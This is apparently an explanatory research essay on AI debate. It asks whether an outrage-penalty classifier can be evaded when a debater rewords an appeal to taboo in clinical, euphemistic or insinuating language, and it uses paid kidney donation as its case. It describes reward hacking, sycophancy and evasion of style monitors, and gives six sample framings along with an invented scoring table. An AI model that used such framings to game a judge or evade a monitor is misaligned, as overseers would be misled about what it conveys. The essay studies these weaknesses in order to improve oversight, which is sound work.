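# How AI debaters can evade a penalty on outrage through euphemism and coded framing

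## AI debate, taboo appeals and the outrage penalty

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Developers can also train models this way by rewarding the winning debater, which makes whatever it did to win more likely next time. On a question of value, a debater may win without showing that its side is better. It can treat the other side's option as something no decent person would consider, and the judge may then never weigh that option. One remedy is to use a classifier to score how outraged each speech sounds, and to cut the debater's reward in proportion to the score. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters under such a penalty, so it is unclear whether it would remove the appeal to taboo or only soften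 its wording.

### The debate protocol

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out a protocol in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains what the other loses, and its only aim is to raise its own chance of winning. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

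In their example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear every argument about every destination, because each debater has a reason to attack the weak point in the other's case.

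AI debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where this holds, honesty is the winning strategy and a limited judge can supervise debaters far more capable than itself. The 2018 paper supported the claim with a theoretical analogy and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six randomly chosen pixels of an image identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the classifier chose the honest debater's answer 88.9% of the time.

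In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solution, in front of a weaker judge that stayed fixed. When they trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

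### Questions without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues could see the hacking only because mathematics problems have known answers, which they kept out of debate training and used only to measure how far the judge had drifted. Most of the encouraging evidence on debate also relies on tasks with known answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming and logic puzzles. They found that a critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings, where the judge endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. The judges that benefited treated what the critic said as a claim to check, while the others merely recorded it. Elasky and colleagues describe it as an untested hypothesis that any of this carries over to domains without a programmatic check.

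Contentious topics can still include questions with right answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) put factual claims about COVID-19 to human judges, who reached 70.1% accuracy after debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also controls for what each judge believed beforehand, which separates the effect of the debate from what the judge already knew. Before that adjustment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be chance. All of these figures measure accuracy, which can only be scored on questions with a right answer.

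Suppose the question is whether living kidney donors should be paid. One debater calls payment monstrous, and the judge votes against it. The judge may have found a good reason or may have overlooked one, and there is no list of correct answers to check against. Without one, we can't see reward rising as accuracy falls, which is how the hacking in mathematics was exposed. Yet Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments and tradeoffs among the tasks that lack ground truth and most need oversight such as debate.

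Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions and kept the 145 on which four models gave stable answers. They then told each model about a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own view, and asked which side it would like to defend. The models tended to pick the side that would suit the judge. They won more often when they defended the views they had earlier professed, but a separate model rated their arguments against those views higher. Without an answer key, it is hard to say whether to reward the winning arguments or the higher-rated ones. The debaters were commercial models working from prompts alone, so the experiment did not train them to favour the judge's side. Their earlier training may have done so, since Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy among the habits that models can pick up when a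 reward model or an AI judge scores their answers.

Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They wondered whether debate could talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments, and they called for experiments on value judgments with biased judges. They also worried that a judge might keep believing one emotionally convincing point after the other side had shown a companion point to be misleading. Some risk remains even with an answer key. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how an overseer can verify the right proposition and still accept an interpretation of the evidence that the debater chose for strategic reasons.

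### Sacred values and taboo tradeoffs

Psychologists studied the refusal to weigh an option long before anyone proposed AI debate. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel et al., 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. A taboo tradeoff sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money. A tragic tradeoff sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

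People resist taboo tradeoffs because they find them offensive, not only because the values are hard to compare. Shoppers compare apples with oranges every day without shame, but Fiske and Tetlock observed in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people are offended even to be asked what their children are worth in money.

In one experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director who has to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation will cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, a six-year-old needs the only available liver just as badly. The researchers also varied how Robert decided (quickly and easily, or after much time and thought) and what he chose, which gave eight versions of the story. Each participant read one version and rated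 the decision on seven-point scales, including how bad, foolish, immoral, unfair and disgusting it was. The table gives the average outrage, where 7 is the most.

| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo tradeoff: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo tradeoff: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic tradeoff: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
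| Tragic tradeoff: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants unsurprisingly disliked a director who kept the money. The first row is more surprising, because Robert saves the boy in both cases, yet participants thought markedly worse of him if he had first considered not doing so. In the tragic version, thinking for a long time counted in his favour. The researchers use the phrase "to compare is to destroy" to mean that when a sacred value conflicts with money, people take offence at someone even weighing the options.

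This is a problem for debate, because the judge's job is to weigh options. Unthinkability framing means presenting an option as one no decent person would consider, so that its merits are never weighed. The term is not Tetlock's, but the mechanism follows from the experiment, since a judge who keeps weighing the option after such a speech risks being judged as Robert was. *The boundaries of the thinkable* (Tetlock and Oppenheimer, 2008) describes how anyone who asks a community what is so special about its sacred value comes across as a "dim-witted or ill-intentioned" outsider. In a debate, the opponent is cast as that outsider, and a careful reply may not help. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on Tetlock's research, recounts a study of politicians who explained their position on abortion. The more fully they acknowledged the tradeoff, the less their own side trusted them. The other side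 gave them little credit for it, and only deeply ambivalent listeners warmed to them.

These refusals can soften when objections are met or the tradeoff is reworded. The same post reports that 90% of people in one survey opposed markets in organs and in adoption. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that their main objections had been met, with vouchers for the poor, a generous guaranteed income, and the failure of every alternative to a market. Opposition fell to 60%, so perhaps a third of it had rested on those consequences, and the rest on something else or on consequences nobody had mentioned. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, notes that people who are outraged by a taboo tradeoff often accept it once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, caution that most of this research involved low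 stakes, and that deference to sacred values has to shrink as the stakes grow. These studies tested people, and a model acting as judge might respond to a taboo more weakly or differently, so models need to be tested separately.

### The outrage penalty

An outrage penalty is an amount that the trainer takes from a debater's reward in proportion to how outraged its speeches sound. The figure comes from a style classifier, a model that scores the wording of a text and not its truth. In symbols:

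R = W − λC

Here R is the debater's reward, W is its chance of winning, C is the classifier's score (for example, from 0 for calm to 1 for furious), and λ is the weight the trainer gives the penalty.

Suppose a heated speech wins 60% of the time and scores 0.9 for outrage, while a calm speech for the same side wins 50% of the time and scores 0.1. Each speech's reward is its win rate minus λ times its outrage score. At λ = 0.1, the heated speech gets 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51 and the calm one gets 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49, so the heated speech still does better. At λ = 0.2, the rewards are 0.42 and 0.48, and the calm speech does better. In general, a heated speech has the higher reward only while the wins it adds exceed λ times the outrage it adds, which in this case means λ below 0.125.

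The penalty also changes the game slightly by letting both debaters gain at once. Without it, their chances of winning add up to 1, so one can gain only at the other's expense. With the penalty, their rewards add up to 1 − λ(C₁ + C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are their scores, so both do better if both lower their scores. Irving and colleagues were wary of payoffs that debaters can raise together, since these invite collusion. Here the debaters would be colluding to lower their scores, which is harmless as long as lower scores mean they are appealing less to outrage.

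Debaters have been penalized for a surface feature before. Kenton and colleagues estimated W by asking the judge eight times and taking the share of votes, then subtracted a penalty for every word over a limit. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won almost every exchange. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though some nuance was lost. This is decent evidence that a crude penalty can work, but the critic had been exploiting length, which a word count measures exactly. Heated language is also a problem (critics trained against a model judge began using capitals and claiming catastrophic flaws), but it is only one way to put an option beyond discussion, and C is only a model's estimate of it. No part of the formula depends on what the judge comes to believe.

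### Should living kidney donors be paid?

Paying organ donors is illegal in the United States. *Markets and Morals* traces opposition to such trades to two sources: a wish to protect vulnerable people from exploitation or coercion, and a feeling that the trade itself would violate something sacred. Both support the same vote but for different reasons, which makes the kidney question a good test case. Tetlock and colleagues included the sale of body parts for transplants in another experiment, with students from campus political groups. Taboo trades as a class drew an average outrage of 4.48 out of 7, against 2.68 for routine purchases such as food or a house, although the libertarian students hardly reacted.

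A bill introduced in the US Congress, the *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), would give a tax credit to living donors who give a kidney without naming a recipient. Its defenders choose their words carefully. In *The End Kidney Deaths Act*, Perlman, McClements and Hausenloy deny that the bill creates a market and speak of honouring a gift. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) surveyed 2,666 Americans and found that many favoured or opposed payment regardless of how many extra transplants it would bring, but about 18% would come to support it if the increase were large enough. For those people, at least, it matters whether a debate gets as far as discussing the extra transplants.

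Take a debater who has to argue against payment. It could do so in six ways.

1. Plain moral argument: "Payment may press poor people into a risk they would otherwise refuse." This gives the judge a reason, and the opponent can answer it with evidence or with safeguards.
2. Open outrage: "Only a monster would put a price on a body." The target is now anyone who would consider the idea.
3. Clinical wording: "Compensation falls outside the range of admissible options." The sentence might come from a committee report. It has no moral vocabulary and no anger in it, and it closes the matter just as firmly.
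4. Selective emphasis: the debater tells one case of coercion at length and leaves out how other donors fared. Every sentence may be true.
5. Insinuation: "One may ask who has always taken an interest in the organs of the poor." The judge gathers that supporters of payment are predators, and the debater can deny having said so.
6. Dog whistle: "We are stewards, not owners, of our bodies." To some judges this is a mild remark about responsibility. Others hear religious doctrine, on which a body is not its occupant's to sell.

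The plain moral argument is a real one. In a kidney vignette from *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, participants read that "mostly the poor would sell their kidneys" and are then asked whether to allow sales anyway.

The other five share similar conveyed claims, meaning what a passage leads a reader to believe, whether or not it is stated. Open outrage and clinical wording convey almost the same thing, that payment is not up for discussion. Insinuation conveys this through the supporters' motives, and the dog whistle through a doctrine that only part of the audience will recognise. Selective emphasis fits this pattern less well. It conveys a factual claim, that payment is normally coercive, and a judge could accept that claim and still believe they had weighed the matter fairly.

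Which of these five does an outrage penalty catch, and does it spare the plain moral argument? A lower outrage score does not answer the first question, because the score can fall while the debater still conveys the same claim. The second question matters just as much, because an argument about poor people under pressure is an argument about a wrong, and people seldom describe wrongs in a neutral voice. If the classifier counts that as outrage, the debater loses reward for raising what may be the most serious consideration on its side.

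## What an outrage classifier measures and what it misses

The penalty λC can act only on what the classifier scores, so a trainer has to decide what C should measure and then find a model that measures it. The easiest option is to use an existing classifier. Researchers have built several that sound suitable, mostly to study social media and political speech, but some detect moral outrage, while others detect moralization, toxicity or emotion of any kind. A speech can score high on one of these and low on the rest.

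### Four different targets

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) count a message as *moral outrage* if the writer is reacting to something that violates their own morals, responds with feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blames someone, holds them responsible or wants to punish them. On the kidney question, an example would be "I am appalled that lawmakers let this bill get so far." The writer is angry and blames the lawmakers, but insults nobody, names no value and states no demand.

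*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) defines *moralization* as the use of a moral value to justify a demand or a position. "Fairness requires that giving a kidney costs the donor nothing, so the state should cover lost wages" does this without any anger. *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* uses a looser definition, under which content is moralized if it presents something in terms of the good of a unit larger than the individual, such as society. By that definition, "More donors would shorten the waiting list" might qualify, and so would most statements about public policy.

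*Toxicity* mostly means rudeness. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. Jigsaw is a Google subsidiary, and its toxicity score was the standard one for years. A comment can be rude without taking a moral position, as in "You plainly haven't read the bill, so stop wasting our time."

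People can express *strong emotion* without accusing anyone or asking for anything, as in "I wept with relief when my brother finally got a kidney." Outrage is an emotion, so a detector of strong emotion would catch it, along with grief, fear and relief.

These targets overlap less than one might expect. Brady and colleagues ran their outrage classifier and a classifier of negative sentiment on the same 26,000 tweets, and the two agreed in only 29% of cases. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* scored the same users for toxicity and for outrage with separate tools, and users with more exposure to misinformation scored higher on both. Toxicity and outrage scores can therefore rise together across thousands of users and still differ on a single speech, which is what a debate penalty has to score.

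Some of a classifier's errors follow from what it is built to detect. "Payment may press poor people into a risk they would otherwise refuse" is a moralization in Becker's sense, since it uses concern for the vulnerable to support an unstated demand. A penalty on moralization would therefore penalize the plain moral argument. Outrage is a better target because its definition requires anger, and the plain argument can be made without anger. But the same requirement exempts "Compensation falls outside the range of admissible options." The definition of toxicity also exempts this sentence, because it is polite and would not make anyone leave a discussion.

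### A classifier built from angry tweets

Brady and colleagues wanted to know whether likes and shares teach people to express more outrage. They had 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users, too many to read, so they built a classifier to label them.

The researchers started with 16,000 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh, whose nomination to the US Supreme Court went ahead in 2018 despite an accusation of sexual assault. The episode had angered people on both the left and the right, so the classifier was less likely to learn only one side's vocabulary. Five liberal and five conservative annotators, trained to apply the three conditions, rated each tweet, and their ratings agreed closely. The researchers then added 10,000 tweets, labelled by experts, about four other episodes, including the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane and a ban on transgender people serving in the military.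 They trained a neural network to predict the labels from the words of the tweets.

The classifier correctly labeled 75% of the tweets held back from training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that contain outrage with the share of outrage tweets that get flagged, was 0.71 out of a possible 1. About 44% of the tweets contained outrage, so a program that always answered "no outrage" would have been right about 56% of the time.

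The researchers say the classifier performs about as well as an expert. When they replaced one of eight expert annotators with it on a sample of 500 tweets, the group's reliability fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. This is a fairly weak test, because the other seven raters were still human and their agreement would keep the figure high even if the classifier were mediocre.

Using the classifier, the researchers found that a user whose outraged tweets drew twice the usual likes and shares expressed about 2–3% more outrage the next day. They also ran two experiments in which a total of 240 participants used a simulated version of Twitter and could earn a bonus by collecting likes. When outraged tweets brought more likes, participants chose them more often over successive rounds. The findings come from people rather than models, but they support the worry behind the outrage penalty that rewarding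 outrage produces more of it.

Brady and colleagues trained their classifier on moral and political talk on Twitter, almost all of it American, and they warn that it may do worse on other platforms and topics. They ask anyone who applies it to new text to check it on that text first. Particular communities may also express outrage in their own ways, which labels based on consensus would miss. Brady and colleagues expect the classifier to be more reliable for tracking changes in outrage over time than for any single estimate. An outrage penalty would use it in the less reliable way, because the debater's reward depends directly on C, the score for one speech.

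A debate speech also looks very different from the tweets in the training data. The outraged examples that the researchers publish contain insults, swearing and words in capitals. The examples without outrage thank a senator, ask everyone to slow down, or link to an airline advert, and none of them calmly condemns anything. The 26,000 tweets probably included some calm condemnations, which are the cases that matter most here, but the published results don't show how the classifier handled them.

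The classifier measures expressed outrage and cannot tell whether anyone feels it. This doesn't matter for a debater, because what the debater feels, if anything, doesn't affect the judge's decision. But the labels the classifier learns from depend on readers' impressions of tweets, which can be wrong. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* that people perceive more outrage in individual messages than is there. A classifier trained on such readers' labels may therefore flag speeches that are merely earnest.

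*Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) describes newer classifiers trained on parallel Korean and English annotations. They separate emotions that condemn others from emotions that respond to others' suffering. In the kidney debate, a trainer could use them to penalise contempt for the supporters of payment without penalising pity for a coerced donor. The penalty would still miss a moral verdict delivered without emotion.

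### Toxicity scores as a stand-in

Many researchers have used a toxicity score as a proxy for whatever they wanted to measure. The score usually came from Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw that scores text between 0 and 1. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop working after 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. They found that researchers repeatedly used the toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning that these are different from toxicity.

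The substitution works badly. One study in the review compared the score with human judgments of incivility in tweets from members of Congress, and F1 never exceeded 0.33 at any cut-off for calling a tweet uncivil. Perspective also regularly missed implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. It flagged harmless text too. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, apparently because the model had learned to associate "gay" with abuse. Similarly, if "exploitation" and "coercion" appeared mostly in furious posts in an outrage classifier's training data, the classifier could raise the score of any speech that contains them, including a careful argument about how to protect donors.

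Hartmann and colleagues also describe problems with the score itself that would affect any penalty that used it. A score of 0.8 reflects the model's confidence that a text is toxic, on the assumption that half of all texts are. It doesn't mean that the text is twice as toxic as one that scores 0.4, or that 80% of readers would object to it. The formula R = W − λC nevertheless multiplies the score by λ and subtracts the result from a chance of winning, as if the two were on the same scale. With a different classifier, the same λ could produce a much harsher or milder penalty.

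Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers ran a well-known set of prompts through a later version, it labelled 49% fewer of them toxic. A change like that during training would weaken the penalty even if the debaters' language stayed the same. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, while a 150-word speech, the longest that Kenton and colleagues allowed their critic, runs to around 900. Trainers who run their own fixed classifier can avoid both problems, but they still have to work out what its scores mean.

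### Moral words and moral demands

A trainer might try to detect moral claims directly instead of going by the speaker's tone. Becker and colleagues tested how well people and language models can do this. They compiled a dictionary of about 3,000 words that often signal a moral point, such as "freedom", "fairness" and "guilt". They used it to build a corpus of 11,503 short German passages from seven kinds of text, including parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and court reports.

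Only 18% of the passages in the training portion were moralizations. The others used moral words to describe something. For example, "Researchers asked donors whether they had felt exploited" contains a strong moral word but makes no moral demand. The true share is probably higher. When three experts rechecked the rejected passages in the test portion, they found 278 more moralizations, which helped bring the share there to 45%, still less than half.

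The two annotators who first sorted the passages had a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good but leaves room for dispute. Experience also mattered, as student assistants found moralizations in 23–24% of a sample of 150 passages, while the project's experts found them in 38% on average. A classifier trained on the students' labels would label moralization differently from one trained on the experts' labels, and it isn't obvious which one a debater's trainer should use.

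Writers left 47% of the demands unstated. One writer noted that women still earn less than men although the German constitution guarantees equality, and left readers to conclude that employers should pay both equally. Speakers in parliamentary debates, the genre closest to AI debate, were more direct and stated 66% of their demands.

Becker and colleagues then gave the detection task to five language models, each with seven different prompts. Cohere's Command A scored highest, with an F1 of 0.78 on full instructions, compared with 0.55 on a minimal prompt. GPT-5 mini went from 0.61 to about 0.74. A detailed definition of moralization improved results, while adding examples or asking the model to explain itself made no consistent difference.

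The models identified too many moralizations, labelling 59% of the 150 passages that way, compared with the experts' 38%. Many of the false positives used words such as "duty" or "responsibility" neutrally. When the models missed a moralization, it was mainly because the demand was unstated. Both kinds of error suggest that the models relied on vocabulary. Five or more moral words appeared in 90% of the passages that nearly all the models and people agreed were moralizations, and in 25% of those they agreed were not.

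The researchers built the corpus by searching for moral words, so they could not find passages that make a moral judgment without them. They might have missed a sentence like "Compensation falls outside the range of admissible options." This gap matters for the outrage penalty because the results show how models handle moral words with and without a demand, but show much less about how models handle a demand without moral words.

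*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) reports that language models detect too little moral content. It used nearly 53,000 posts from Twitter and Reddit, which annotators had marked for five "moral foundations", or broad types of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. With a simple prompt, the models missed between 54% and 90% of the posts that appealed to loyalty or sanctity.

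They did much better when the question was whether a post had any moral content. On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 18% of moral posts and wrongly flagged 37% of the others. A more elaborate prompt cut the misses to 7% but raised the false alarms to 63%. This fits Becker's findings. The models readily detect moral content, often where there is none, but have trouble identifying which value a text appeals to.

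This weakness matters most for sanctity, which covers appeals to things that people hold sacred, because taboo tradeoffs depend on those things. A model that checks speeches for sacred values could easily miss the appeal to sanctity in "We are stewards, not owners, of our bodies." A smaller model that Skórski and Landowska trained for the task did better, but its F1 on sanctity in the Reddit posts was still only 0.44, compared with 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.

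The miss rates may be somewhat inflated, because a post counted as an appeal to sanctity if even one annotator marked it as one. A model whose label matched the majority's would therefore sometimes be counted as missing an appeal. The models in both studies also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

### The same standpoint in calmer words

None of this evidence comes from comparing different wordings of the same claim. The closest test comes from research on hate speech. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) pairs each of 4,745 openly hateful posts with a "soft" version, which supports the same hostile standpoint with calm reasoning about values such as safety or tradition, and compares how often detectors catch each version.

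Their account of how a calm text can carry a harsh conclusion applies just as well to the kidney debate. It divides an argument into parts, only two of which appear on the page:

- Shared belief (stated): "A trade that draws mostly on people in debt takes advantage of them."
- Datum (stated): "Most people who would sell a kidney are in debt."
- Premise (unstated): Paying for kidneys takes advantage of people.
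- Rule (unstated): A decent society doesn't even consider a practice that takes advantage of people.
- Conclusion (unstated): Payment is not up for discussion.

The reader combines the shared belief with the datum to reach the premise, and then applies the rule to reach the conclusion. Neither step is logically certain. The argument would fail if most sellers were not in debt, but the opponent has to notice the unstated parts before attacking them.

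If the rule were "A practice that takes advantage of people needs strict safeguards," the two stated sentences would stay the same but belong to a plain moral argument. A classifier given only those two sentences cannot distinguish the two arguments. It would need the rest of the speech, or some evidence of what the judge inferred from it.

Su and colleagues tested twelve detectors of four types. They also made two vaguer versions of each soft text, one that refers to the target group indirectly and one that also hints at the hostility. The table gives the average percentage of hateful items that each type of detector caught.

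| Type of detector | Explicit | Soft | Soft, group disguised | Soft, hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers trained on hate speech (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Large general models (2) | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Smaller open models (4) | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Models built for content safety (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

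The small classifiers did worst, and one caught none of the soft texts. They are also the most tempting choice for an outrage penalty, because training involves scoring a huge number of speeches and they take little compute to run. General language models did better, although GPT-OSS-20B, which is designed to reason at length before answering, caught fewer soft texts than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

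Detection was hardest when the target was a political group or a social class. Su and colleagues attribute this to hostility phrased as a policy proposal, which resembles legitimate debate. GPT-5 mini, for instance, caught 73% of the explicit attacks on "elites" but 20% of the soft ones. A debate about whether to pay kidney donors is closer to these cases than to a post full of slurs.

The drop in scores from explicit to soft posts comes partly from how the researchers chose the posts. They kept an explicit post only if more than seven of a panel of eleven detectors had flagged it. About half of the twelve tested detectors were on that panel, so scores on explicit posts were bound to be high. But GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 weren't on the panel, and their scores also fell, from 92% to 70% and from 83% to 36%.

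Some of the soft texts also failed to convey the hostility they were meant to. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 cases and could infer a hostile standpoint in 85% of the soft texts, 76% of those that disguised the group and 64% of those that disguised the hostility. Not flagging the others was arguably correct. Still, the annotators' 64% for disguised hostility is three times the detectors' 21%, so unclear texts don't explain most of the gap.

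Another weakness of the table is that every item in it is hateful, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. When Su and colleagues added calm texts that argue for a friendly conclusion, the models often couldn't tell which way a calm argument leaned. GPT-5 mini classified 72.6% of the mixture correctly, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and GPT-OSS-20B 55.1%. Human annotators usually could tell, and their majority vote matched the intended label 85.7% of the time on a balanced sample of such texts.

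In a final experiment, the researchers gave three of the smaller models some of the missing parts of the argument. Qwen3-4B had caught 23.0% of the texts with disguised hostility. It caught 92.4% when given the unstated premise, and 94.2% when given the rule as well. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail because they don't reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it.

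At least part of the gain has a simpler possible explanation. The premise is often hostile in itself, so adding it makes the text less soft, and the model may just be reacting to the new words. The experiment also reports no results for harmless texts, which might have drawn more flags too. In the kidney example, the plain moral argument and the unthinkability framing share the premise that payment takes advantage of people, and they differ only in the rule. Adding the rule made little difference for Qwen3-4B, but it was already at 92.4%, so there was little room for improvement. Still, a detector can respond to a calm text once someone has written down what the text implies, and some of the proposed repairs to the measure build on this.

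### Scoring the six wordings

A trainer could check a classifier before using it in a penalty. Suppose the trainer collects 100 speeches against paying kidney donors in each of the six wordings, and the classifier flags any speech that scores above 0.5. The table below compares what it flagged with what it should have flagged. The numbers are invented but follow the general pattern of the studies above.

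| Wording | Should it be flagged? | Flagged | Not flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain moral argument | No | 35 | 65 | 35 false alarms |
| Open outrage | Yes | 92 | 8 | 8 misses |
| Clinical wording | Yes | 4 | 96 | 96 misses |
| Selective emphasis | Yes | 20 | 80 | 80 misses |
| Insinuation | Yes | 15 | 85 | 85 misses |
| Dog whistle | Yes | 3 | 97 | 97 misses |

The classifier flags 169 speeches, and 134 of those flags (79%) are correct. But 500 speeches should have been flagged, so it catches only 27% of them. Excluding selective emphasis, which could be considered a different kind of fault, would raise this only to 29%.

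The first two rows cover the obvious cases of calm and heated speech. On those 200 speeches, the classifier is right 78.5% of the time, slightly better than the 75% that Brady and colleagues reported for theirs. A tester who used only those two rows would see no sign of the classifier's problems on the other four.

Lowering the classifier's cut-off enough to catch most of the clinical speeches would also wrongly flag nearly all of the plain moral arguments. Plain arguments tend to score higher than clinical wording because they mention poverty, pressure and harm.

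If the trainer deducts 0.2 from the debater's reward for each flagged speech, a plain moral argument loses 0.07 on average and a clinical one loses 0.008. If both kinds of argument win equally often, the debater earns more reward on average by declaring payment inadmissible than by explaining whom it might hurt.

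## Euphemism and clinical wording

The invented scores above suggest that a debater could escape most of an outrage penalty by calling payment "inadmissible" instead of "monstrous". The switch helps only if the calmer sentence still sways the judge. No published experiment appears to have compared the two wordings in a debate, but psychologists have tested whether a milder word for an act changes what people think of it.

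### What counts as a euphemism

A *euphemism* is a mild or indirect expression used in place of a more unpleasant one. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022) gives the examples "passed away" for "died" and "armed conflict" for "war". A *dysphemism* is a harsh or derogatory expression used in place of a more neutral one. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024) gives the example "he is worm food now", said of someone who has died. It also links dysphemism with high emotional arousal and euphemism with low arousal, so an outrage classifier would probably catch many dysphemisms and few euphemisms.

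People often use euphemisms to be polite, as when they say "passed away" to spare the listener's feelings. But a euphemism like "armed conflict" may only make a war look better than it is, and a speaker can be polite without euphemism, as in "I respect my opponent, who is wrong about this."

Technical terms can be hard to tell apart from euphemisms. "Nephrectomy" sounds milder than "cutting out a kidney", but surgeons use the word because it is exact. One test is to replace the term with the plainest words available. If the reader loses no information about the thing described, the term served only to influence their attitude toward it.

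| Original | Plainer version | What the original adds |
|---|---|---|
| "The donor had a laparoscopic nephrectomy." | "Surgeons took out the donor's kidney." | The surgeons worked through small cuts. |
| "Donation is contraindicated in people with kidney disease." | "People with kidney disease shouldn't donate." | The reason is medical. |
| "Payment is contraindicated." | "Nobody should pay donors." | Nothing about payment, though it sounds like a doctor's finding. |
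| "Donors receive a token of gratitude." | "Donors receive money." | Nothing, and it hides what the token is. |

"Contraindicated" passes the test in one sentence and fails it in another, so a trainer can't apply the test with a list of banned words. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* makes a similar point about "between jobs", which can be a euphemism for unemployment or a literal description. A list would also go out of date. Lee, Feldman and Peng (2022), in *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task*, mention the "euphemism treadmill", in which words gain or lose their euphemistic meaning over the years. *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism* (2021) points out that euphemisms also differ between cultures because taboos do.

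A more serious difficulty is that a speaker's choice of word can be informative. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of research on wording, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that people often have good reason to respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. In one experiment they describe, people read a news report about an alleged sexual assault. Some versions called the accuser the victim, and others called the accused man the victim of a false allegation. Readers tended to side with whomever the report called the victim, but only if they cited that language as an influence on their judgment. These readers seem to have assumed that the writer chose the label for a reason.

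That assumption is fair for most speakers, but not for a debater, which argues the side it was given. When a debater calls payment "inadmissible," the judge can't tell from the word whether any authority has ruled payment out. In a debate, the test should therefore count only the information a term adds about the option itself.

### Softening an option and forbidding one

A debater whose own side carries a taboo can soften it with mild language. In the kidney debate, that debater is the supporter of payment, who might speak of honouring a gift, as defenders of the US bill do. The opponent needs a calm term for ruling payment out, such as "inadmissible" or "contraindicated", rather than a gentle name for it.

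Euphemism and clinical wording are easy to confuse because both replace a harsh word with a mild one. "Honouring a gift" is a euphemism for payment, while "inadmissible" is a clinical way to state the verdict on that payment. Most experiments on euphemism concern names for acts.

In those experiments, people condemned an act less when it had a milder name. They may also take a condemnation less seriously when it is mildly worded. If so, the outrage penalty would be fairly useful even against debaters that switch to milder words, because they would lose some of their power to put an option beyond discussion. But "inadmissible" may have an authority that "monstrous" lacks, because it sounds like a ruling by someone entitled to decide. Research on euphemism provides some evidence about the loss, but assessing the possible gain requires evidence about technical language.

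### Experiments with milder words

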